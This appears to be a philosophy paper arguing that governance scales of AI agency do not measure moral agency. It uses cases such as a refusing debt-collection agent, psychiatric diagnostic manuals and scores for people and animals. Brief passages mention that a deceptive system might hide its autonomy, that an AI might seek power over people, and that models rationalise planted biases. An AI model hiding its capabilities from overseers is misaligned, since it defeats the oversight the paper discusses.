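In all three versions, the agent marks Marta as unavailable on Thursday night and finds the same next best schedule. In terms of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's maze, the same passage is closed and the remaining route has the same number of steps. The goal also takes about the same number of words to describe in each version. A rater who gave one version GC.4 would have to give the others GC.4 too.

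A human dispatcher who understood the constraints would treat them differently:

| Constraint | What would remove it | What else the dispatcher would see |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Another department pays the difference | Nothing, since going over budget need not wrong anyone |
| Law | The authorities suspend the rule | Marta may still be too tired to drive safely |
| Promise | Marta says she would rather work | If an emergency forces the company to break the promise, it owes her an apology |

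The law is a mixed case, because legal limits often have moral reasons behind them. One dispatcher may obey limits on driving hours for fear of a fine, and another because tired drivers can cause fatal crashes.

We can't tell from the schedule which way the agent treats the promise, but we might if circumstances changed. Suppose a manager deletes the note about Thursday. An agent that treated the promise as a limit would now give Marta the run, although deleting a record of a promise doesn't release anyone from it. If the note stays, such an agent might give Marta an afternoon run that ends 300 miles from her father's hospital, which satisfies the constraint but defeats its purpose. Suppose also that a month later another driver's mother is dying, and nobody has promised him anything. A dispatcher who understood why Marta needed the night off would at least ask whether he needed one too.

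One could object that even the budget is a reason for the agent. Dung discusses Patrick Butlin's argument that model-based reinforcement learning systems act for reasons. These systems represent what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be, so on Butlin's view they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this ability is only a developed form of goal-directedness. Acting for reasons in the fuller sense may require a system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. Dung puts this reflective ability on a separate dimension, intentionality, and holds that a system could in principle score high on planning and low on intentionality.

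Because of the words "given their goals", the promise counts for the agent in Butlin's sense only as long as someone has made keeping it one of the agent's goals, but Marta's claim on the company doesn't depend on whether anyone has done so.

We could also ask the agent why it left Marta off the run. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The schedule that keeps the promise shows moral performance. If the agent wrote that Marta ought to be with her father, that would be some evidence of competence too, but a model's stated reasons can mislead. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites research in which language models rationalised biases that the researchers had planted, without mentioning the biases.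 It also describes a "facsimile problem", which is that nothing about the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in it. Deleting the note or introducing the second driver would therefore be a better test than asking for an explanation. The agent's goal-complexity level would stay the same whatever the result.

### Generating goals

GC.5 requires a system to generate its own goals without limit. This seems to bring the scale close to self-government, because Formosa and colleagues think a fully autonomous agent sets its own goals.

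Producing goals is easier than setting them in that sense. A program could endlessly generate goals such as "count the windows in Lisbon" or "sell the office furniture" by joining verbs to nouns at random. If it were connected to a very capable planner that carried out each goal, the combined system would arguably meet the definition of GC.5. But it would have no view about whether any of the goals was worth pursuing.

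A more realistic system would generate goals because they served a goal it already had. If a shopkeeper told it to increase sales, it might decide to learn about the neighbourhood, then to start a newsletter, then to buy up a competitor. These goals are new, but each is a means to the shopkeeper's end, and the definition of GC.5 doesn't distinguish new means from new ends. In a technical note on this level, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the capacity to "fundamentally reformulate goals in response to environmental perturbations". A system with this capacity might drop the newsletter because nobody read it, but never drop a goal because pursuing it would be unfair to someone.

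Generating new goals may not be necessary for moral agency either. A nun may take nearly all her goals from her order, and a junior clerk may take his from his employer. We still hold them responsible, because we expect them to refuse if told to do something wicked. The ability to assess and reject a goal is closer to what moral agency requires than the ability to invent one.

Generating goals could still be a useful sign because, as with greater freedom, we could watch what the system chose. If it abandoned a profitable goal after learning whom it would hurt, and then avoided similar goals in unrelated work, that would be fairly good evidence that it responds to moral reasons. It would also be evidence if the system understood the harm and went ahead anyway for reasons it could state, since moral agents can choose badly. But a rater could award GC.5 without finding out how the system made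 either choice.

### Planning and foresight

Planning counts towards agency for Chan and colleagues, and plan length is one of the measures of goal complexity that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest.

Moral agency requires some grasp of consequences over time, because many acts are wrong only because of what they lead to. Selling a car is fine unless the seller knows the brakes are about to fail. A four-year-old who leaves a farm gate open doesn't connect it with cattle on the road an hour later, which is largely why we don't blame him. An adult who leaves it open is negligent, because she could have thought ahead. She also needs foresight to answer for it, since making amends or promising to be more careful means planning her own future behaviour.

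Planning is a plausible precondition of moral agency, but a short horizon may be enough. A spiteful remark is wrong because of an effect it has within seconds. A fraudster may plan years ahead, and someone who pulls a stranger back from the kerb plans about a second ahead, but both are moral agents.

Dung's account of planning shows why meeting the precondition gives so little positive evidence of moral agency. For Dung, a planner must have learned to recognise instrumental value, the value an outcome has because it makes a later one possible. His example of a minimal planner is the scrub jay, a bird that stores food for later. People do not hold scrub jays morally responsible for their actions, even though the birds can plan in this sense.

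Instrumental value is also too narrow for moral foresight, because it covers only what helps or hinders the planner's own goals. An agent scheduling work on a building site might predict the traffic and weather for the next six weeks and have concrete delivered at five every morning, when the roads are empty. The families next door would lose sleep, but that wouldn't affect when the building is finished, so a planner sensitive only to instrumental value has no reason to predict it. Chan and colleagues' definition doesn't fill this gap, because it also counts predictions over a long period. A climate model that makes predictions for the next century would satisfy that part of the definition without planning anything.

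Agents can now complete very long tasks. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, summarised as a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks that take people up to 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the result. But METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

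These measurements don't show whether a model that can work for 16 hours would notice that it was wronging someone. According to METR's description of its original tasks, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments", and none of the tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. So a model could complete such a task without dealing with anyone it might deceive or let down.

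Hours are also an uneven measure of competence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that it is much easier for a system to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who used hours as a proxy for goal complexity would have to allow for this before drawing conclusions about moral agency.

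### Generality and moral situations

If its opponent had a heart attack, AlphaGo would keep choosing moves. It cannot recognise a reason to stop, because it can only play Go. A system that could respond to the emergency would have to understand something about bodies and what people need.

Much of what we need to know to act well isn't specifically moral. An office assistant has to know something about pregnancy, promotion and gossip to see why she shouldn't tell the manager about a colleague's pregnancy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a road-map by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence in language models, according to which this competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them non-moral. So moral agency plausibly requires some breadth of understanding.

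The generality levels measure how many kinds of task a system can do, and none of their definitions mentions moral tasks. A system could reach G.3 by writing sonnets, proving theorems and composing melodies without learning anything about how people get hurt. A shepherd with little schooling might be bad at most of the work that G.4 covers, but he can still see that it is cruel to mock a grieving neighbour.

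Research on language models shows how much can vary within a single level of generality. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six would presumably rate at least G.3, as ChatGPT-3.5 did. In the first experiment, the models and a group of people without philosophical training responded to 12 short moral scenarios from earlier research. The researchers kept the best human response to each scenario. A separate group of 590 assessors compared pairs of responses on criteria such as which better identified the morally important features and which gave better reasons.

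The models did at least as well as the humans on every question. GPT-4o did best at identifying the important features, with an advantage equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of its comparisons with the human responses. But the published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and they left out most of the irrelevant detail of a real situation. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant features with irrelevant ones. On these, several models were significantly worse than the humans at finding the relevant features.

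*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that papers reporting such weaknesses have overstated them. In the study, frontier models and humans each listed considerations for judging moral analyses of particular cases. The models' lists captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on the human lists and contained at least 2.26 times as many unique relevant considerations. This is good evidence that recent models can identify moral considerations when asked. It is weaker evidence that they would notice one while working on another task, such as a delivery schedule, which is closer to what Kilov and colleagues tested in their second experiment.

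Among language models, generality may correlate fairly well with moral knowledge, because the text from which they learn about law and medicine also contains a lot of moral argument. The correlation need not hold for other machines. A robot that learned many kinds of warehouse and kitchen work by trial and error might be very general without knowing anything about promises.

A G.5 rating would add no evidence of moral competence beyond what the tests used to award it had already provided, even though G.5 requires a system to do every cognitive task that humans do. Judging whether a manager is exploiting a trainee is presumably one of those tasks, so a G.5 system would have to do it, at least as a matter of moral performance. A rater would therefore have to test the system's moral judgment before awarding G.5.

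## Checking what the scales leave out and why

A scale can give evidence only about what its dimensions cover. The governance dimensions cover a system's independence, power and competence, but not its moral capacities. Any list of the properties that make something an agent might have this gap, or the gap might come from the purpose for which governance researchers made their lists. Comparing their lists with those that other researchers made for different purposes helps to decide between these explanations.

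### Lists for three purposes

Dung wanted an account of agency that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other, with animals and with people. He grades agency on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek out some states and avoid others. Bacteria have a little of it, because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli. A pocket calculator has none, because there is no state it keeps trying to reach.
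- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without anyone's prompting and, at higher levels, to rely on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

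Much of Dung's list resembles that of Chan and colleagues, because he cites them for efficacy and takes his definition of planning from them almost word for word. His main addition is intentionality, which requires beliefs. He understands beliefs as information that a system can combine with different goals and revise when it gets new evidence. A hiker who believes a bridge is down can use that belief to choose another route today and to warn a friend tomorrow, and she will drop it when she sees the repaired bridge. An intentional agent can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, as the hiker does if she decides saving an hour isn't a good enough reason to wade across the river.

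Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, had a more practical aim. He wanted criteria for deciding whether a system based on a language model behaves well enough for people to use it where its decisions matter morally. Applied to an AI receptionist at a doctor's surgery, his ten criteria would cover the following:

- Moral concordance: it behaves in line with widely accepted moral principles, for example by not lying about waiting times.
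- Context sensitivity: it adjusts to circumstances, for example by not reading out test results to a patient who is on speakerphone at work.
- Normative integrity: it keeps to its stated values in every case, so it doesn't offer earlier appointments to callers with a posh accent.
- Metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement, for example about assisted dying.
- Systemic resilience: it keeps behaving well when someone tries to trick it into revealing a patient's records.
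- Trustworthiness: its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- Corrigibility: the staff can correct it, and the correction lasts.
- Partial transparency: it gives a useful account of how it reached a decision, even if its inner workings remain obscure.
- Functional autonomy: it does all this without constant supervision.
- Moral imagination: it finds good responses to new dilemmas and, ideally, criticises bad rules, such as one that turns away patients with no fixed address.

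The table below groups dimensions that are roughly similar. The governance column combines the characteristics from Chan and colleagues with the dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

| What the list grades | For governance | For a theory of agency | For machine ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness, long-term planning, goal complexity | Goal-directedness, planning | None |
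| Working without direction | Underspecification, autonomy | Autonomy | Functional autonomy |
| Affecting the world | Directness of impact, efficacy | Efficacy | None |
| Range of tasks | Generality | None | None |
| Acting for reasons | None | Intentionality | None |
| Judging moral questions | None | None | Moral concordance, context sensitivity, metaethical awareness, moral imagination |
| Keeping to values | None | None | Normative integrity, systemic resilience |
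| Openness to inspection and correction | None | None | Partial transparency, corrigibility, trustworthiness |

The governance researchers' entries are all in the top half of the table, while Brophy's are mostly in the bottom half. Working without direction is the only row filled in all three columns, and its meaning differs between them. Suppose a delivery robot follows fixed rules all night with nobody watching, and sometimes knocks cyclists over. It might reach A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ladder, because it needs so little oversight. Dung would rate its autonomy lower, because its designer fixed its behaviour in advance and it learns nothing. It would do badly on functional autonomy, which Brophy measures by how well a system works independently while keeping within ethical limits.

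Intentionality, as Dung defines it, is closer to moral agency than anything in the governance column, since someone who acts on a moral reason is acting for a reason. But it covers reasons of every kind. A burglar who passes over a house because it has a dog acts for a reason, and may well endorse it on reflection, though the reason isn't a moral one. Dung explicitly sets aside the literature on moral agency, because acting on moral reasons is a specific form of agency and not a requirement for agency in general.

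Brophy's criteria are full of moral vocabulary, but he doesn't intend them as tests for moral agency. He assumes that systems based on language models are not moral agents and describes them as "simulating moral agency". He accepts a comparison with an actor who portrays a virtue without having it, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. On his assumptions, a system could meet all ten criteria and still not be a moral agent.

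This is an assumption about the systems, not a result of applying the criteria. A functionalist might reply that a system that met all ten criteria in enough varied cases would give us good reason to doubt the assumption. But that reply depends on the moral criteria in the lower half of the table, which have no counterpart in the governance scales.

### What the governance scales omit

Suppose a pharmacist gives a patient the wrong pills and notices an hour later. To deal with this as we expect of a responsible adult, she draws on several capacities that no governance dimension covers:

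- Moral concepts: she can see that hiding the mistake would be wrong, and not merely against company policy.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: because the patient is in danger, she phones him at once, even though it may cost her her job.
- Moral understanding: she knows why the patient has a right to the truth, so she can also work out what to tell his worried daughter.
- Answering for her acts: she can explain what happened, apologise, dispute an unfair accusation and accept a fair penalty.
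- Self-assessment: she can ask whether she rushed because the patient had been rude to her, and decide not to let that happen again.
- Consciousness: she feels awful about it.

Accounts of moral agency differ on which of these are necessary. Semler's account, for example, includes the first three but not consciousness. Every account that requires more than the power to cause good or evil also requires at least one item on the list.

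The other two columns of the table fill some of the gaps. Dung's intentionality covers part of self-assessment, and Brophy's criteria cover the outward signs of having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons. Brophy deliberately does not require understanding. He argues that we should accept "sound confabulation", his term for a coherent and ethically well-reasoned justification of a decision, even though it may not reflect how the system reached that decision. He points out that, according to research in moral psychology, people often reach a moral judgment by intuition and construct their reasons afterwards.

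Brophy's standard makes sense for his purpose. A patient who wants to know why the receptionist moved her appointment needs an explanation she can check and challenge. But a model can confabulate its stated reasons, and a confabulated explanation is poor evidence of moral understanding. People confabulate too, but we can hold them to their explanations. If the pharmacist said she had called the patient because he had a right to know, we would expect her to call the next patient for the same reason, and we would trust her explanation less if she didn't.

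None of the lists includes answering for one's acts. Corrigibility is different, though it may look similar because it also concerns what happens after a mistake. A photocopier can be repaired without resistance, but it can't answer for its errors. The pharmacist can also argue that a criticism is mistaken, which is part of answering for what she did.

Corrigibility can even conflict with moral agency. Brophy discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape. A system that learned morality from texts of Huck's time might condemn him, and Brophy hopes that a system with moral imagination would side with him instead. But if its overseers shared the morality of that time, they would treat this verdict as an error, and a perfectly corrigible system would accept their correction and condemn Huck. Brophy wants systems to have both moral imagination and corrigibility. His definition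 of corrigibility refers to "evolving moral norms" as well as human feedback, but this helps only if the norms are improving.

Every list also omits consciousness, so the omission isn't specific to governance scales. Dung leaves it out for two reasons. Consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and if agency depended on it, every dispute about which systems are conscious would also be a dispute about which systems are agents. He also wants agency to explain differences between animals and AI systems that theories of consciousness don't explain. He leaves open whether a being without consciousness could reach the highest level on all five of his dimensions.

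A high governance score doesn't show whether a system has any of the pharmacist's capacities. The scales leave those capacities out, but that is no evidence that the system lacks them, just as a swimming certificate that doesn't record whether its holder can read is no evidence that she can't.

### An agent that declines a task

A debt-collection firm tells each of two AI agents to email 2,000 people, warning them that bailiffs will come on Monday unless they pay. The firm has no plans to send bailiffs, and some of these people have already paid. One agent sends the emails. The other declines and tells the firm that the emails would frighten people into paying money they don't owe. Both agents have the same tools and permissions, and they do equally well on other tasks.

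The refusal is the most morally interesting thing that either agent has done, but it makes no difference to their ratings:

| Dimension | Effect of the refusal on the rating |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It shows that the agent doesn't act only as its principal dictates, so the agent is above A.0. Choosing a subject line for the emails would show this too. |
| Efficacy | None. The agent could still send the emails. |
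| Goal complexity | None. The agent could still divide the job into steps and carry them out. |
| Generality | None. The agent can work in as many domains as before. |
| Underspecification, directness of impact, long-term planning | None, for the same reasons. |
| Goal-directedness | Possibly lower, because the agent acts less as if someone had built it to collect money. |

A rater could avoid lowering the goal-directedness level by crediting the agent with a broader objective, such as collecting money honestly. But the two agents would then get the same rating, and someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which agent had sent the emails.

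The refusal might count toward Dung's intentionality if there were evidence that the agent had considered the reasons for sending the emails and rejected them. But it would count equally if the agent had declined because sending so many emails might get its account blocked. Brophy's moral concordance would record that the agent had done the right thing.

Even a record that an agent acted rightly doesn't show why it did so. Suppose a third agent also declines, but only because its developer installed a filter that blocks any email containing the word "bailiffs". *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing language models by whether they pick the right action in a moral scenario. It argues that a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is highly unreliable, especially in new or ambiguous situations.

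The firm could reveal the difference by changing the task. If it replaced "bailiffs" with "enforcement officers", the agent with the filter would send the emails, although they would be just as dishonest. If the firm really had booked a visit and wanted to give people fair warning, the filter would block an email the firm had good reason to send. An agent that declined the original task because it was a deception should refuse the reworded task and send the genuine warning. That would be some evidence that it responds to moral reasons, but a governance scale has no place to record it.

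People treat refusals as important in moral development. Chai and Railton cite research showing that, as early as age three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. They argue that a child needs this kind of independent judgment to be safe when no adult is watching, and when the adult watching is mistaken or abusive.

### Why governance researchers left these capacities out

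Chai and Railton observe that definitions of "agent" and "agency" vary, as do the purposes for which people introduced these concepts. They think it may be better not to look for a single correct definition and to treat agency as having many dimensions. Their own list shows how a purpose can shape the choice. They are interested in how acting on the world helps a system become more intelligent, and they name seven capacities:

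- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having goals
- forming expectations about what each behaviour is worth
- making decisions
- planning and monitoring oneself
- learning from the difference between expectation and outcome
- doing all of this without outside control

Expectation and learning are essential to their argument, but neither governance list includes them as dimensions. Chai and Railton mention self-reflection and self-regulation in light of norms only later, among the capacities involved in more sophisticated agency.

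Governance researchers want to know how to supervise a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain how each of their dimensions should guide oversight. Autonomy indicates how closely someone needs to monitor the system, and efficacy indicates how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that the system is doing what people want. An overseer can check a document summariser by comparing its summaries with human-written ones. That doesn't work for a system that makes long-term trade-offs between competing values, so the overseer may need ways to examine its internal reasoning. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough.

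For governance purposes, it matters little whether a harm comes from malice, indifference or a calculation. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that an algorithm trained to predict what users like may shift the users' interests instead of improving its predictions. Such an algorithm might do its users a lot of harm without having any concept of harm. If a governance scale counted only harms from systems that understood what they were doing, it would miss this one.

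Regulators also need properties they can observe. Dung notes that a system's autonomy and efficacy typically show in its behaviour, although a deceptive system might hide them. To assess intentionality, researchers would need to test whether the system can reflect on its own reasons, perhaps by tracking its internal representations. Dung thinks this is possible, but it would be a lot of work for a regulator with many products to assess.

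Leaving out the mind also lets people who disagree about it use the same scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe three philosophical views of agency. On the first, an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions. The second counts some unplanned actions as agency, such as catching a falling object by reflex. The third picks out agents that can reflect on their own desires. Because their own account requires no human-like mental states, it covers a robot that finds its way around a room and does complex things there without human-like beliefs about the room. Philosophers who hold any of the three views could give the robot the same level.

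Chai and Railton point out that governments can fine a company or break it up, even though nobody supposes that companies have moral emotions or a unified psyche. They think the law could treat AI agents similarly.

Chan and colleagues also kept moral agency out of their list to keep humans accountable. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they didn't want developers to use it as an excuse. So besides disclaiming moral agency and consciousness, they state that their notion of agency is specific to algorithmic systems and isn't meant to define agency for humans. If the list had included a dimension for answering for one's acts, a developer could have pointed to a system's high score when something went wrong.

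Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list leaves out moral capacities partly because they derived it from seven computer science definitions, but its purpose also matters. They took candidates from the definitions and chose among them partly out of an interest in impact. One of the definitions, by Park and colleagues (2023), describes simulated characters that form opinions and "remember and reflect on days past" as they plan the next day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this definition in support of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but they didn't make reflection a dimension. Reflection isn't a common feature of the seven definitions, which would be a good reason to leave it out. But generality isn't explicit in every definition either, and they kept it partly for its value in forecasting impact.

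In discussing catastrophic risk, Dung asks which of his five dimensions would matter if an AI system tried to gain power over people. He thinks goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning are all relevant, but that it is unclear whether intentionality is. A system that can revise its goals on reflection might be harder to predict, or it might be less likely to seek power in dangerous ways. Someone choosing dimensions to track risk would therefore have good reason to include the first four and leave out intentionality, the one closest to moral agency.

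This explanation has a weakness, because safety may depend on moral capacities. Chai and Railton argue that a powerful AI agent wholly under its user's control would not be safe if the user were malicious. They think AI agents need some ability of their own to identify dangerous situations and some discernment in responding to them. If they are right, regulators should want to know whether the debt-collection agent would refuse, and a future governance scale might include a dimension for recognising harm to others. High scores on that dimension would be better evidence of moral agency than any current score. The omissions are therefore a choice that suited the researchers' purposes, and others could choose differently.

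### Whether a scale's origin matters

A scale can be evidence of something its makers never had in mind. A doctor investigating a flu outbreak can use a school's attendance register to see when children fell ill, even though the school keeps it to satisfy the education authorities. Dismissing the governance levels only because of their origin, without judging them on their merits, would be a genetic fallacy.

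This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the disclaimers settle the matter. But a scale's purpose also affects what is in it, as the register shows. If a teacher calls the names at nine o'clock, a girl who goes home with a fever at ten counts as present. A boy on a skiing holiday is marked absent just like a boy with flu. The register doesn't cover weekends. None of this matters to the education authorities, but the doctor has to correct for all of it before she can draw conclusions.

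A scale's purpose mainly affects which dimensions it includes, where the cut-points between levels fall, and what evidence people collect to validate it. Psychiatry offers a well-documented comparison, because courts regularly use diagnostic manuals that psychiatrists wrote for other purposes.

#### The choice of dimensions

Psychiatrists use two main diagnostic manuals. The World Health Organization publishes the ICD for many kinds of health workers worldwide, and the American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM mainly for psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* (Rix, 2026) reports that the latest ICD includes 11 disorders that the DSM-5 does not. One proposed explanation is that the ICD gives priority to public health needs. A lawyer who didn't find one of these conditions in the DSM-5 might wrongly conclude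 that it wasn't a disorder.

For judging moral agency, the governance scales have a much larger gap than 11 missing entries. The ratings never included the relevant information, so no rater can recover it by reading the existing levels more carefully.

#### The cut-points

A.3 systems still need a person for critical decisions, while A.4 systems, in certain circumstances, don't. That distinction makes sense for deciding when someone must be on call. For moral agency, an important distinction might be between an agent that avoids lying because of a rule and one that understands what is wrong with lying, and either could be at A.3 or A.4.

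A similar mismatch arose in an English court case about whether doctors could lawfully treat Mr B, a detained psychiatric patient, without his consent. An independent expert argued that they could not, because Mr B had never met the manuals' criteria for mania or hypomania, a milder form of mania. The criteria required symptoms to last at least seven days for mania and four for hypomania. The court accepted that the four-day minimum was arbitrary and that the expert had applied the criteria too rigidly. It concluded that such criteria should not determine the answers to legal questions.

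Some cutoffs are doubtful even for their original purpose. Rix quotes the psychiatrist Joel Paris as saying that when a diagnosis requires, for example, five symptoms out of nine, nobody knows whether requiring four or six would be more valid. The governance levels are at least as uncertain, and using them to judge moral agency adds a further doubt, because a cutoff that suits oversight may not suit moral agency.

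#### The evidence for validity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their efficacy matrix needs refinement, and they want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to take part. They hope the result will be tools for consistently evaluating the *causal impact potential* of AI agents. If this work succeeds, it will show that a system at E.4 can change its surroundings more than one at E.2, but not that either system understands what it is doing to anyone. The linking premise will therefore still lack support.

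#### A warning for courts

The DSM-5's "Cautionary Statement for Forensic Use" warns courts about this kind of reuse. As Rix quotes it, the statement says there is a risk of misuse because of the "imperfect fit" between the law's ultimate questions and the information in a clinical diagnosis. It adds that the manual defines mental disorder for the purposes of clinicians, public health workers and researchers, so the definition may not meet every technical need of courts and lawyers. In most situations, a diagnosis doesn't imply that someone meets a particular legal standard.

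The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who drafted the statement, explains in *DSM-5 and Forensic Psychiatry* that the diagnoses are for clinical purposes. In *Introduction to the Special Section on DSM-5 and Forensic Psychiatry*, Wills and Gold (2014) write that a diagnosis can't by itself establish how responsible someone is for his behaviour. If a man with schizophrenia drives off in a stranger's car, the diagnosis may be correct, but the court still has to find out whether he knew that the car wasn't his.

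The caution doesn't forbid courts to use diagnoses. Wills and Gold say that the law often requires a mental disorder before it will consider, for example, a disability benefit, because people believe that disorders are meaningfully associated with reduced abilities. But they add that the main issue in a forensic evaluation is often the impairment, not the diagnosis. Courts can also find an impairment without a matching diagnosis. In a 2022 Scottish case, the court found that sexual abuse at a Catholic boarding school had caused a former pupil a psychiatric injury, although the injury didn't fall within the DSM-5.

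A governance score is less suited to judging responsibility than a psychiatric diagnosis is. Psychiatrists base their diagnostic criteria on people's mental states and the impairments disorders cause, both of which often affect how responsible someone is. Governance researchers deliberately designed their scales so that raters can apply them without judging mental states.

Readers are also more likely to miss the governance scales' warnings than the DSM's. Rix reports that few courts and tribunals seem to be aware of the DSM's caution, although it appears under a bold heading. Chan and colleagues put their disclaimer in the introduction, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put theirs in a footnote. Someone who sees a profile such as A.3/E.3/GC.4/G.3 in a report or a product comparison will probably see neither disclaimer.

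## Testing the scales on cases where moral agency is agreed

Psychologists who develop tests can check a new one by giving it to groups already known to differ in what it is meant to measure, which they call the known-groups method. If five-year-olds who are still learning the alphabet score higher than fluent adults on a reading test, the test doesn't measure reading, however sensible its questions look. The method suits the governance scales because hardly anyone disputes that an ordinary adult is a moral agent, or that dogs and toddlers aren't morally responsible for what they do.

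We would learn more from a scale failing this test than from it passing, because a scale can rank the clear cases correctly and still measure something other than moral agency. Shoe size, for example, also separates adults from five-year-olds. Which cases are clear depends on the account of moral agency, and Floridi and Sanders might accept a dog as a moral agent. The method therefore works only for accounts on which we can hold moral agents responsible.

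### Ranking the four published profiles

Ranking the systems requires a way to compare whole profiles. Adding up each system's levels gives AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 13 and the Waymo car 14, so the Waymo car, a driverless taxi, would have the most agency.

But such totals depend on how someone happens to number the levels. Adding also lets a high level on one dimension make up for a low level on another, yet a trainee pilot's excellent eyesight can't make up for not knowing how to land. Similarly, if moral agency has several requirements, as Semler holds, a being that has no idea what wrongness is gets no closer to meeting them by working longer without supervision.

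Dung offers a rule that avoids adding. One system has more agency than another if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. He wrote the rule for his own five dimensions, but it works equally well for the four that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude ranks higher. It is ahead on three dimensions and level on generality. |
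| Claude and AlphaGo | Claude ranks higher. It is ahead on three dimensions and level on autonomy. |
| Waymo and AlphaGo | Waymo ranks higher on all four. |
| Waymo and Claude | No order. Waymo is ahead on autonomy and efficacy, Claude on generality. |
| Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5 | No order. Waymo is ahead on three dimensions, ChatGPT-3.5 on generality. |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo | No order. ChatGPT-3.5 is ahead on three dimensions, AlphaGo on autonomy. |

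Waymo no longer leads, because no system outranks either it or Claude. Renumbering the levels can't change these results, since the rule uses only their order. Changing either of the two most doubtful ratings wouldn't affect them either. All six rows would come out the same if AlphaGo got E.3 for its mastery of Go, or if ChatGPT-3.5 got GC.2 for its weakness at dividing up requests.

To judge this ranking, we need to know the correct one. Semler argues that no current AI system is a moral agent, and Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the demanding requirements for moral agency. If they are right, the four systems should all rank equally at the bottom. The scales instead place them at different levels, but a defender could reply that some non-agents are closer to the threshold than others.

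We can't settle that from the four profiles, because none of them describes an agreed moral agent. Similarly, trying out a blood test for malaria only on healthy people would show whether it gives false alarms, but not whether it detects malaria.

### Scoring people and animals

The agreed moral agents are all people. Nobody has published agentic profiles for people or animals, so the levels below are unofficial. They apply Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions as literally as possible and treat whoever supervises the person or animal as its principal. The four cases are:

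- A prisoner works in the prison laundry, where an officer tells him when to start, watches him and unlocks every door.
- A woman with locked-in syndrome is fully alert and spells out words with her eyes while her husband reads them from a letter board.
- A two-year-old plays in a park, with her father close enough to grab her.
- A dog without an owner lives around a fishing port and feeds itself.

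| Case | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | A.1 | E.3 | GC.5 | G.4 |
| Woman with locked-in syndrome | A.1 to A.4 | E.2 or E.3 | GC.5 | G.4 |
| Two-year-old | A.2 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.3 |
| Dog | A.5 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.2 |

Both adults get GC.5 because they can come up with their own goals and interpret vague requests. G.4 is a little generous, since many adults would struggle with most kinds of intellectual work. The two-year-old can drag a chair to the counter to reach a biscuit, which takes several steps toward one goal. She also talks, sorts shapes and draws, so she gets G.3. The woman's autonomy level has a wide range because the ladder doesn't separate deciding from doing, and she makes her own decisions but can carry out almost none of them without help.

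The autonomy scale ranks these cases in nearly the reverse order of their moral agency. It puts the dog four levels above the prisoner and the Waymo car three levels above him. Yet we can blame the prisoner if he steals his cellmate's letters, and nobody would blame the dog for stealing a fish. The efficacy scale puts the prisoner, the two-year-old and the dog at the same level, and it may put the woman below all three.

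Goal complexity and generality do better, since both place the adults above the child and the dog. But Dung's rule still does not rank the prisoner and the dog relative to each other, because the dog scores higher on autonomy. A measure of moral agency should be able to separate the two.

The rule gives a clearly wrong answer about moral agency when we compare a person with herself at another time. It implies that the woman had more agency before the stroke that paralysed her, because she ranked higher on efficacy and no lower on anything else. Similarly, by this rule the prisoner will have more agency on the day of his release than he has now. Dung accepts that locked-in syndrome reduces agency, which seems fair if agency is partly the ability to get things done. But the woman is as much to blame for a lie she spells out now as for one she told before the stroke, so she has not lost any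 moral agency.

#### The scales are only for AI

A defender could object that nobody designed these scales for dogs or prisoners. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define every level of autonomy for an "AI system", and most definitions mention a principal, which a stray dog doesn't have. Chan and colleagues didn't mean their list for humans either.

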